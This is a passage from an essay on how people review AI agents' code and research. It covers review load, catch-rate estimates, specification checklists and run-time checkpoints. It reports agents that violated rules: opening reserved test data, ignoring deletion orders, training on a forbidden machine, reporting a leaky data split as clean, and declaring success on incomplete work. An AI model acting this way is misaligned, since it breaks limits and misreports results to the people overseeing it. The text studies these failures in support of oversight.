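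A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Cleaner code would therefore make comments rarer, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

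Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. On its face, this suggests that the company cut human review by a lot and lost nothing.

That conclusion warrants caution. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level by the researchers' model, but they made up a smaller share of all pull requests, which grew 1.8 times. A fault also leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, faster than the total, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data and couldn't tell whether those fixes were for new faults or old ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, which is weak evidence against a surge of new faults.

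He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and they accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. This seems right to me. Few reverts could mean that the code was good, that the AI reviewers caught what people no longer caught, or that the product still had unnoticed faults. The last possibility is more of a concern in research, because an unfair baseline in a paper doesn't cause a crash that would reveal it.

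The company's delays show why a queue is a poor measure of review quality. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion, and the delay then shortened in 2026. But for changes that received a written human comment, the same measure was still about 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before volumes rose. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed careful review, not because reviewers were catching up.

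### Evidence from other firms and projects

Chen and Stratton cover many more firms than He and colleagues, and their numbers have changed as the data grew. Jellyfish, the engineering analytics company that supplies the data, described a preliminary version with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The August 2026 version covered 718 firms with data up to March. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the November 14 version covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million work events up to August. The study relies on firms having adopted AI tools at different times, and assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

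The estimated effects of coding agents are larger in the November version. Lines of code rise by 44% after a firm adopts agents, compared with 30% in the August version, and pull requests rise by 35.7%, compared with 23%. Finished tasks rise by only 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rises by 56.1%. Changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, the review itself takes 58.5% longer, and reviewers leave 38.6% more comments per change.

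These firms seem to have responded differently from the company that He and colleagues studied. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%. That increase nearly matches the 44% growth in lines of code, so on average people put about as much review effort into each line as before, though this calculation is rough because it divides one estimate by another. People still did most of the reviewing, even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools.

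Woodruff had argued that teams usually respond to much more code by approving it without reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing the paper's figures. Woodruff then overcorrects by treating the gap between new code and finished work as faults that reviewers caught. Some of the gap could be changes still waiting in the queue, or tasks that now take more pull requests to finish. More comments could also mean that reviewers caught the same share of a larger number of errors.

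Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. Like the result for reverts, this is consistent both with reviewers keeping up and with users not yet having reported faults, and the study has no data on outages. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The result may not last, partly because careful review slows output. In the paper's simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. A manager who wants the larger increase can shorten the review queue by asking for less careful reviews.

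Reviewers' knowledge also limits how far a firm can expand review. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A firm can quickly reassign people to review, but they need longer to learn an unfamiliar system well enough to see what is wrong with a change. The same is probably true of research, where a reviewer who has never run a medical imaging experiment may not notice that the scans in two datasets came from the same patients.

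In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects as they moved from human review to review with language models and then with agents. Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, often reached a decision faster than human-only reviews. But no combination of people and AI did better than people alone on both speed and quality, and most had more signs of poor quality.

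The study measures quality by warning signs in the process, such as a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines or a wait of more than two days. Another sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer run on every change would trigger this sign however good its reviews were. The speed measure has a similar weakness, because it divides the waiting time by the size of the change, and agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. Zhong and colleagues show that faster review doesn't guarantee a healthier process, but we can't tell from their data whether agents or people catch more defects.

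Surveys add little about catch rates, but they show that reviewers are uneasy. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if firms believe that human review can't keep up. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated changes.

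### Estimating a reviewer's own catch rate

None of these field studies can supply a value of c for a particular team, because none of them counted the errors present. A team can make a rough estimate by having a second person review some of the same work. The first step is to record how many items each reviewer handles in a day and how many minutes each one takes. The team then draws a random sample of items from light days and another from heavy days, including items that the reviewer approved. A second reviewer examines them with more time and full access to the logs, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the agent's summary. The estimate is

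c ≈ errors that both reviewers found / errors that the second reviewer found

Suppose the first reviewer spent 30 minutes per paper on light days and 15 on heavy days. The second reviewer finds 20 errors in the light-day papers, of which the first reviewer had caught 12, a catch rate of about 60%. In the heavy-day papers, the first reviewer had caught 8 of 20, or 40%. With so few errors, the 95% ranges are wide, at about 39% to 78% for light days and 22% to 61% for heavy days. They overlap, so the team should keep adding to the samples before concluding that the load made the difference.

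To estimate the catch rate at other loads, the team can fit a simple curve with diminishing returns, as in Lijo's model:

c(t) = m × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here t is the number of minutes per item, m is the catch rate the reviewer would reach with unlimited time, and h is the number of minutes it takes to reach half of m. In the example, doubling the time from 15 to 30 minutes multiplies the catch rate by 1.5, so h is 15 minutes, which makes m 80%.

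| Minutes per paper | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 23% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 60 | 75% |

Some curve of this kind will fit nearly any two measurements, so testing it requires a measurement at a third load. The curve also overestimates how much short reviews catch if a reviewer needs the first ten minutes to understand the experiment. In that case, a 7.5-minute review catches almost nothing beyond typing errors.

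The estimated catch rate is probably too high, because some errors are invisible to both reviewers. If a third of all errors are invisible to both, an estimate of 60% means a true rate of 40%. A second reviewer who comes from another team, or who reruns part of the analysis, will share fewer blind spots with the first.

The sample should come from ordinary work, so that errors are as rare as usual. A special test batch, including one with deliberately seeded errors, can make reviewers look better than they are if it contains too many errors, as with the screening radiologists' 12% and 30% miss rates. But rare errors take a long time to collect from ordinary work. If one item in 20 contains an error, even a perfect second reviewer has to read about 400 items to find 20 errors. A team that can't review that many can still track the minutes spent per item and the share of reviews that include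 a written comment. If both fall as the load rises, the team should assume a lower catch rate until it has evidence otherwise.

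## Reviewing the specification before the run

A specification may be only a page long, so a reviewer can read it carefully even when many finished papers are waiting. There are no results yet, so the reviewer has to imagine how an agent could follow the instructions exactly and still produce something misleading. Using the same checklist every time helps.

### A checklist, applied to the X-ray experiment

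Suppose a researcher tells an agent to "find out whether method A is better than method B at reading chest X-rays". Almost any experiment would satisfy that instruction. The last column of the table gives a more precise specification, which A could fail to meet.

| Item | What the reviewer asks | X-ray specification |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could A lose? | With equal tuning, does A sort this hospital's scans into healthy and diseased more accurately than B? |
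| Metric | How could a program score well without doing the task? | Accuracy on a test set that is half healthy and half diseased, plus the share of diseased scans found |
| Data split | Could anything from the test set reach the agent? | 2,000 test scans, one per patient, from patients who don't appear in training; labels on a separate server; a second hospital's scans held back for a final test |
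| Baselines | Would someone who prefers B call this fair? | 20 tuning trials for each method, on the same validation scans |
| Sample size | Could the test detect a difference that matters? | Enough scans to detect a two-point gap |
| Stopping rule | When must the agent stop, and which runs count? | Five final training runs per method, scored once; all ten count |
| Claims | What may the paper conclude from each possible result? | Four conclusions, written in advance |

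The metric needs the closest review. If nine in ten test scans were healthy, a program that called every scan healthy would score 90%, which beats the 89% that B scored in the earlier example. The same program would score 50% on a test set that was half healthy and half diseased. Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. For example, if most of the diseased scans came from one ward, a program could learn to recognize that ward's scanner instead of the disease. Agents found shortcuts in Anthropic's data that its researchers had missed, so it may be worth having a separate agent spend an hour trying to raise the score by any means before the real run starts.

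The sample size depends on the smallest gap the team cares about. Both methods read the same scans, so the information comes from scans on which only one of them is right. Let d be the share of such scans and g the true gap in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of test scans is roughly

n = 7.8 × (d − g²) / g²

If exactly one of the two methods is right on 8% of scans and their accuracy differs by two percentage points, the experiment needs about 1,550 scans. With 500, it would detect the difference about a third of the time. The formula ignores variation between training runs, so 2,000 scans is a sensible number.

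It is easiest to write the permitted claims as a table, with a row for each way the result could come out.

| 95% interval for A's lead over B | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | A was more accurate on this hospital's scans |
| Entirely below zero | B was more accurate on this hospital's scans |
| Includes zero and stays within two points either way | Any difference is probably smaller than two points |
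| Includes zero and extends beyond two points | The experiment could not tell |

None of these rows allows the abstract to call A better for medical images in general. The last row gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without a finding to announce, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't have. The specification should also require the agent to report a failed run instead of filling in the missing results.

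Some decisions need a person's approval as well as a sentence in the specification. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geographic data that must get a person's approval for the research idea, and again before it uses any synthetic data. The second approval would address the undisclosed synthetic datasets that Luo and colleagues found.

### The same checks for a coding task

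For code, acceptance tests do most of this work. They run the finished software and decide whether the person who asked for a change should accept it. Suppose the issue reads "make patient search faster by caching results". A reviewer could replace it with five tests:

- Repeating a search within ten minutes makes no second call to the database.
- After someone edits a patient's record, the next search shows the new version.
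- A search with no matches returns an empty list, not an error.
- Users never receive cached records that they aren't allowed to open.
- The median time for a recorded set of 1,000 searches is under 200 milliseconds.

The agent can build any kind of cache but can't edit the tests. The first test rules out a cache that stores nothing, which would have passed one of the flawed benchmark tasks described earlier.

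The tests need checking too. The first test should fail on the existing code, which has no cache, and so should the last if search is as slow as the issue implies. The other three probably pass already, so the reviewer needs a deliberately broken version to test them against, such as a cache that never refreshes. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required two different correct programs to pass the tests, and a program with one deliberate mistake to fail them, for each of the 100 tasks in its coding benchmark.

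### Registered Reports

Some psychology journals have tried reviewing a study's question and methods before the researchers collect data, in a format called a Registered Report. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

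The gap could arise even if every positive finding in ordinary papers were correct. Suppose 44 of every 100 studies find an effect, and journals publish all of those but only two of the other 56. About 96% of the published papers will then be positive. But the literature as a whole would be misleading, because 54 studies would be missing from it. Researchers can also get a positive result by trying different analyses until one works, in which case the paper itself is misleading. Scheel and colleagues think that Registered Reports plausibly reduce one or both of these problems.

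Some of the 52-point gap probably comes from which researchers choose Registered Reports. A promise to publish any result is most attractive to researchers who expect a negative one. Many early Registered Reports were also replications, often of findings that people already doubted. Both factors would lower the share of positive results even if reviewing the plan had no effect, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the review.

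The format also combines the review with a promise to publish. A team that reviews an agent's specification gets only the review, unless the instructions also state that a negative result counts as a finished job.

### Agents rarely say that an instruction is vague

A team that skips this review relies on the agent to ask when something is unclear. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers took 51 prediction tasks with a clear target and made the target ambiguous. One task was to forecast bicycle rentals by predicting a column called "count". They renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value".

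The five tested models predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks and flagged the problem in their final answers at most 4% of the time. The code ran and the submissions were valid, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

When the agents could ask one question and get a truthful answer, GPT-5.4's rate of wrong targets fell from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 39% to 4%. But the agents were poor judges of when to ask. In a second set of tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed the metric from the instructions. Under a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, GPT-5.4 never asked what the metric was. Under a more permissive prompt, agents also asked about clear tasks, and many of these questions were about style. Training can improve this judgment. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, though it still missed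 about one in seven.

Li and colleagues tested newer models on incomplete software requests based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. A simulated client had the full requirements and answered the agent's questions.

| Share of tasks that passed every test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed throughout the work | 26% | 13% |
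| Questions allowed only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Both are small models, but even the best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67% of the tasks when it asked its questions before starting. Agents did worse when they could keep asking during the work, perhaps because they mixed up old assumptions with new answers. They also stopped asking too soon. When they were ready to start, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. So when an agent has no more questions, a reviewer can't assume the specification is complete.

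Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate session. The code met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent answered correctly about it, and 34% to 68% of the time when the agent answered incorrectly. This suggests that a reviewer can quickly check an agent's understanding before approving a run by having it explain in its own words what it will measure and what would count as failure.

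Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a missing detail loses its value during a run. They left a detail out of the instructions and supplied it at different points. On short tasks that involved software tools, agents given the goal at the start succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80% of tasks. The figure was 78% when they received the goal a tenth of the way through, 44% when they received it halfway, and 40% when they never received it.

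The paper's other results are less clear. It concludes that details about the input data stay useful until about halfway through a run, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. It also claims that answers in the second half of a run do more harm than good. But in its own code-repair tasks, a goal supplied 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Each goal result comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model. The safest conclusion is that the goal should be clear before the run starts, and that a late correction may still be worth making.

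### What plan-first coding has shown

Many programmers now have an agent write a specification or plan before any code. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds code based on one's own specification "a lot less effort to review". If that is generally true, time spent on the specification also saves time reviewing the code.

The measured benefits are less convincing. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, read online discussions and examined 266 code repositories. Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared the two approaches found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that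 model providers charge for) and took about twice as long, and the team could not show that the code was any better. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites other studies reporting error reductions of up to 50%, but calls the evidence nascent.

The evidence that first drafts contain defects is better. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects. An AI reviewer checked each planning document against a fixed list. In 15 of the 20 documents with surviving records, the first review found a defect serious enough to block the next stage. Some documents that had passed review had new blocking defects after revision, so a reviewer should reread the specification after the last edit. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these defects would have harmed the finished work.

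A reviewer with little time should start with the parts of a plan that agents tend to leave incomplete. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' plans with checked lists of what the plans should contain. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to change the code, 64.5% of those about how to change it, and only 41.6% of those about constraints and how to validate the result.

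*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and argues for auditing the specification instead of the generated code. But many practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study had seen agents depart from a specification while implementing it.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran a Gemini-based mathematics agent in December 2025 on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a public website. An automated checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

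| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Fifty of the 63 mathematically correct answers (79%) were useless, so announcing 63 solved Erdős problems would have misled people. The researchers spent the most time at the end, checking whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it.

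Most of the misreadings occurred because nobody had given the agent the website's explanation of its conventions for technical terms with more than one valid meaning. Adding a page on these conventions to the shared instructions would have reached all 700 runs. The agent might not have solved any more problems, but the mathematicians would have had fewer empty solutions to examine.

Checking every problem statement in advance would have been much less efficient. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 117 hours, and the agent found correct arguments for only 63 of the problems. Experts might also have missed some flaws. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied the statement from a paper by Erdős, but the paper's statement was wrong. The team learned this from outside experts after the agent had solved the flawed version.

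A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, because the computer checks the proof only against the statement it is given. Erdős problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n where, among other conditions, a + b exceeds n by at least a certain amount. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that the original wording set no upper limit on this excess, which made the problem trivial as written. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system first solved one version of the problem before it was clear which version Erdős had meant. Participants in an online forum then settled on the intended version, and GPT-5.2 Pro adapted the earlier argument to it.

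### Fix the test and leave the method open

Problem 728 illustrates a common objection to early review, that people often discover what they meant only after they see an answer. Some developers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues said their intent kept changing as they built. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed on average 69% of their later-added requirements in the first quarter of the conversation and the remaining 31% after that.

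A short pilot run can expose many of these problems if it uses data that the final test won't use. The team then revises the specification and freezes it. Amendments should still be possible, but the team should record the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen test scores. Changing the metric before anyone sees the scores corrects a mistake, but a later change may just select the measure that makes the result look better, so the result then needs fresh test data.

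Length is another problem. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, a typical project held 19 specifications of about 670 words each, or nearly 13,000 words. Most people who used the tools read only parts of the specifications or left the review to other agents. The part a person must approve should therefore fit on one page, and the agent can keep its longer plan elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues also advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria, even when agents write everything else. Most participants who did so, or who reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a challenge, though this is only an association.

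A detailed specification can also make the work worse, as Anthropic found when it gave agents a fixed sequence of steps. In the repositories, 77.6% of specifications included implementation details. Many named particular functions or library versions, which can go out of date even if the software's purpose stays the same. Agents may then follow the outdated text. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs in which agents without a corrective instruction followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of their choices.

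These problems come mostly from fixing the method, whereas the checklist fixes the test. To tell the two apart, a reviewer can ask whether changing a detail would change what the result means. In the X-ray experiment, the number of tuning trials has to be fixed because extra trials for A would make the comparison unfair, but the agent can choose which settings to try. Some choices of method also affect what the result means, so the agent can't, for example, replace B with a simpler method or train on the test scans.

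### Signs of a bad specification

Repeated amendments are one sign of a faulty specification. The workflow that Abdo and Brom studied had no rule for changing the task list during a run, but the coordinating agents added numbered amendments anyway, and the researchers approved them. An occasional amendment is normal in a long run. If agents have to amend the same item in several runs, the reviewer should correct the template those runs share.

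Results that are correct but useless are easier to miss, because no test fails and nobody reverts anything. A team can count them by asking whoever requested each run whether the result answered their question and, if not, which checklist item was wrong.

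## Checking during the run

An agent can depart from even a careful specification, for example by loading the wrong data or changing the success criteria halfway through. To catch this before the run ends, a team needs a rule for when to check the agent's work.

### Four ways to trigger a check

| Trigger | What the reviewer sees | Cost in stalled work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stage | A finished piece of work, such as the prepared data | The run waits at every stage, even when nothing is wrong | Misses errors that the agent makes after the check |
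| Reported uncertainty | A question and the agent's account of the problem | Small if questions are rare, but they can come at any hour | An agent that is confidently wrong never asks |
| Costly or irreversible action | The proposed action and the reasons for it | A wait before each such action | Cheap, reversible steps can also ruin a result |
| Random sample | Logs and files at an arbitrary moment | None, if the agent keeps working | Misses most errors that occur only once |

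Checks can come at fixed stages that suit the experiment. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI-run instrument that analyzes the composition of materials. Its experimental plan includes pauses at which an agent accepts the measurement, corrects a setting, retries a limited number of times or holds the run for a person to review. Some series of measurements can't be interrupted, so the check comes after the whole series.

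An approval can go out of date when the agent returns to an earlier stage. *FARS* (2026), an account of a fully automated research system, warns that agents may add experiments nobody asked for, change the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. If the agent rebuilds a test set after a reviewer has approved it, the pipeline should stop for another review. A program can detect the change by comparing the current files with the approved ones.

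Uncertainty checks use little reviewer time, but they only work if the agent can tell when it might be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. A rule that pauses the run when confidence drops below 50% could miss most of such an agent's failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, although it still helped to rank cases by risk. A team could therefore review the least confident tenth of decisions instead of using a fixed threshold, but this would still miss confident mistakes such as the wrong columns in the Ambig-DS tests.

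Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates when they asked agents to look for bugs in the work. An agent can also stop when it faces a choice, regardless of its confidence. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), a separate agent decides after each research cycle whether to pause for a person, and one reason to pause is that the suggested next steps are incompatible. AutoResearchClaw, Liu and colleagues' pipeline, pauses less often at stages where the researcher usually approves, so a person who approves everything without reading it will get fewer chances to catch an error.

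The case for stopping a run for human review is strongest before expensive or irreversible actions, because a later check can't undo them. NORA, the geographic research agent built by Zhou and colleagues, leaves decisions about data provenance, fabrication risk and computing costs to people. But Agent Laboratory's switch to synthetic data, which Luo and colleagues found in its logs, was cheap and easy to reverse, so a trigger based on cost would have missed it.

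Random checks work best against errors that recur. If a reviewer examines 10% of runs and catches 60% of the errors in them, an error that occurs in one run has a 6% chance of being caught, while one that recurs in 20 runs has a 71% chance of being caught at least once. Random checks also show how many errors the other triggers miss, since they include runs in which the agent was confident and did nothing expensive.

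Waiting for a reviewer can take longer than the review itself. If the agent reaches a gate at 1 a.m. and the reviewer arrives at 9, a ten-minute check delays the run by more than eight hours. With eight reserved GPUs at $3 an hour each, the wait wastes $192. One question can also hold up several agents. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system in which a pause in one agent also pauses the agent that started it, and so on up the chain. The system saves its work before waiting, and an agent can stop spending if nobody is there to answer. Other pipelines could do the same, and could also release their reserved machines.

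### A pilot gate

If a team can afford only one fixed check, the best place for it is probably after a small pilot, when there is something to inspect and most of the budget remains. Suppose the 40 tuning trials and 10 final training runs in the X-ray experiment cost $1,000 in total. The agent first spends $50 on short versions of A and B. It trains them on a tenth of the training scans, scores them only on validation scans, and stops. The reviewer then checks five things:

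1. The agent loaded the right data. The number of scans and the share of diseased ones match the specification, no patient appears in both training and validation data, and 20 scans picked at random look like chest X-rays with plausible labels.
2. The two conditions produce different results. A and B should disagree on at least a few scans. If their predictions are identical, both runs probably used the same method.
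3. The score depends on the labels. If the agent shuffles the training labels and trains again, accuracy on a balanced validation set should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 80%, the answers are leaking in from somewhere.
4. B performs about as well as earlier work would suggest for a training set of this size.
5. The projected cost of the full experiment fits the budget.

A program can do most of this, leaving the reviewer to look at the scans and any failed checks. AutoResearchClaw already rejects ablations with identical code before running them. *Grounded autonomous research* (2026) describes a computational physics pipeline with a pilot stage that is close to the fourth check. This stage tests the software and reproduces published results before the pipeline moves on to new calculations.

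If the review takes half an hour and costs $75, the gate costs $125 including the pilot. Suppose one experiment in five has a fault that would ruin the results, and the gate catches 80% of such faults. By the break-even rule, the gate pays for itself if a fault would waste more than $781 (125 / (0.2 × 0.8)). A fault missed here would waste the $950 still unspent, so the gate is worth its price even before counting any harm to readers.

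The reviewer should release the rest of the budget only if every check passes. Otherwise the agent fixes the fault and repeats the pilot, up to a fixed number of times. *EviGraph* (2026) has a similar rule. The system records its predictions before the pilot and compares them with the outcome. If there isn't enough valid evidence, it can revise the pilot but can't start the full experiment. If it runs out of retries, the run ends as incomplete.

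None of the five checks tests whether A is ahead. Detecting a two-point gap reliably takes about 1,550 scans, so a pilot scored on 200 would give almost no evidence about which method is better. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made the mistake of comparing six approaches on too little data. A pilot also can't reveal errors that begin later, such as rerunning the final training until a lucky score appears.

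Some systems use pilots to choose between ideas. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model runs a small pilot when earlier experiments don't settle whether an idea deserves a full test. On 25 machine learning topics, the system scored 0.674 overall, compared with 0.596 for AutoResearchClaw, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. The largest gain, from 0.442 to 0.582, was in whether the conclusions followed from the results. A language model did the scoring, and the system also reuses lessons from earlier experiments in the same run, so the pilots may not account for all of the improvement. The study doesn't measure what a human gate would achieve, but it suggests that stopping for pilots need not increase a run's token use.

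### How well people find errors in an agent's record

Whatever triggers a check, the reviewer has to find the error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out web tasks and records its plan, actions and screenshots.

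In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could watch, interrupt or take over, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant spotted a different assumption, that the family lived outside the state, only because they happened to be watching.

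In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary for finished tasks and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of this difference. But participants' explanations suggest that the format also mattered, since those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

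The third study compared the ordinary record with an interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence for them.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the published averages. People using the new interface took less time but caught no more errors, and those who missed an error felt more confident that they were right. The small rise in overall accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

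The 54% catch rate is a rough figure because it is based on only 24 wrong answers per interface. Half of the answers were wrong, which should have made errors easier to find than in ordinary work, where they are rarer. The tasks were also short, and participants could redo them in a browser. A reviewer who opens a two-day experiment in the middle has far more to read and can't quickly repeat it. The most useful lesson for that reviewer is to start with the list of requirements and look for evidence that the run meets each one, instead of judging whether the agent's steps sound sensible. The agent's explanations are a weak substitute for that evidence, because visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do.

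### What people did in two long runs

Few teams publish what they did while an agent was working. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) logged their interventions over about ten weeks while one agent ran roughly a hundred experiments to design an image-recognition network.

The log has nine entries, from the original instructions to the decision to stop. In between, the researchers gave the agent access to the literature, moved it to larger datasets, told it to read its full research log and asked for bolder ideas. They also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active periods, which would total 70 to 140 hours if every day of the ten weeks was active. The nine entries therefore represent a small part of the human effort. The log also leaves out some repairs described elsewhere in the paper, such as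 a script that simplified reports from the computing queue.

Giving the agent access to papers and permission to change code seems to have improved performance the most. The share of its proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and its best accuracy on the first dataset rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. But several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

Another intervention corrected a false assumption. On the small dataset, the agent gained 0.68 points by turning off mixup, a technique that blends training images. It carried that setting over to a larger dataset and didn't retest such choices until the researchers told it to. It then gained 0.77 points by turning mixup back on. Without the researchers' instruction, a reader could have concluded that mixup was generally harmful for this kind of network.

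People were present every day and intervened nine times to keep the agent productive, but none of the interventions fixed a basic weakness in how it chose its results. The agent kept any change that beat the current best score, even if the gain could have been luck. One such change gained 0.01 points, or one more correct image in 10,000. The team didn't budget for repeating every accepted experiment, so some of the smaller gains are probably noise.

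The second log comes from an appendix to *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for working out how a model makes decisions. Claude Code spent 25.5 hours improving one such method, during which it tried 78 variants and received 22 human inputs.

| Type of input | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, restarts, permissions and logging | 15 | Kept the run going; one permission opened up files that the agent needed for an early improvement |
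| Research direction | 3 | One ended a plateau; two led to nothing useful |
| Clarifying a constraint | 1 | Ruled out an experiment that would have broken the rules |
| Code from the researchers | 3 | Made evaluation about five times faster |

After 21 experiments with little progress, the researchers told the agent to "try more radical approaches". It then came up with a technique that beat the best existing method for the first time. Similar encouragement later led it to spend 4.5 hours on ideas that all made the results worse. The researchers say the first instruction was their most consequential input, which seems right as far as performance is concerned.

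The human input that did the most to prevent misleading results was probably a single sentence about a constraint. The agent had proposed altering the test inputs to learn more about the model, but the benchmark gave every method the same ten examples to work from. A higher score would then have come partly from extra information, and a reader would have credited the method. A program that rejected altered inputs could also have prevented this, without anyone having to notice the problem.

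### Rules that only exist in writing

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous run in which nothing enforced the rules. A program built from language models was doing the research for SetScope, a tool that names a song while the band Goose is still playing it. The program chose its own experiments, and Meiklejohn worked from its reports.

In the first project, the program learned to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. Meiklejohn had told it to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the program had paired the recordings before splitting the pairs at random, so the same recording could appear in both sets with different partners. This rewarded the program for recognizing recordings it had already seen. The score fell once the split was correct.

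Meiklejohn eventually abandoned that project and began a second one with written rules against the earlier mistakes. One rule was not to assume that the first and last 90 seconds of every track were composed and the middle improvised. The program's first implementation used 90 seconds anyway. Another rule reserved 25 recordings for a final test, but the program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. Meiklejohn also told it to delete all files from the first project. More than a thousand remained in shared storage, and a later project loaded 131 of them, though this barely affected its results.

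Meiklejohn concludes that a natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce one. Code should enforce the rules instead, by rejecting any data split in which the same performance appears on both sides, keeping the final test data locked until someone records its release, and tracking where each file came from. If the running code contradicts the written method, the run should stop before it produces anything that depends on the error.

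Safdar and Saadeldin instructed their agent not to train models on the shared login computer, but it tried to do so anyway. The problem ended when they added a script that blocked the command.

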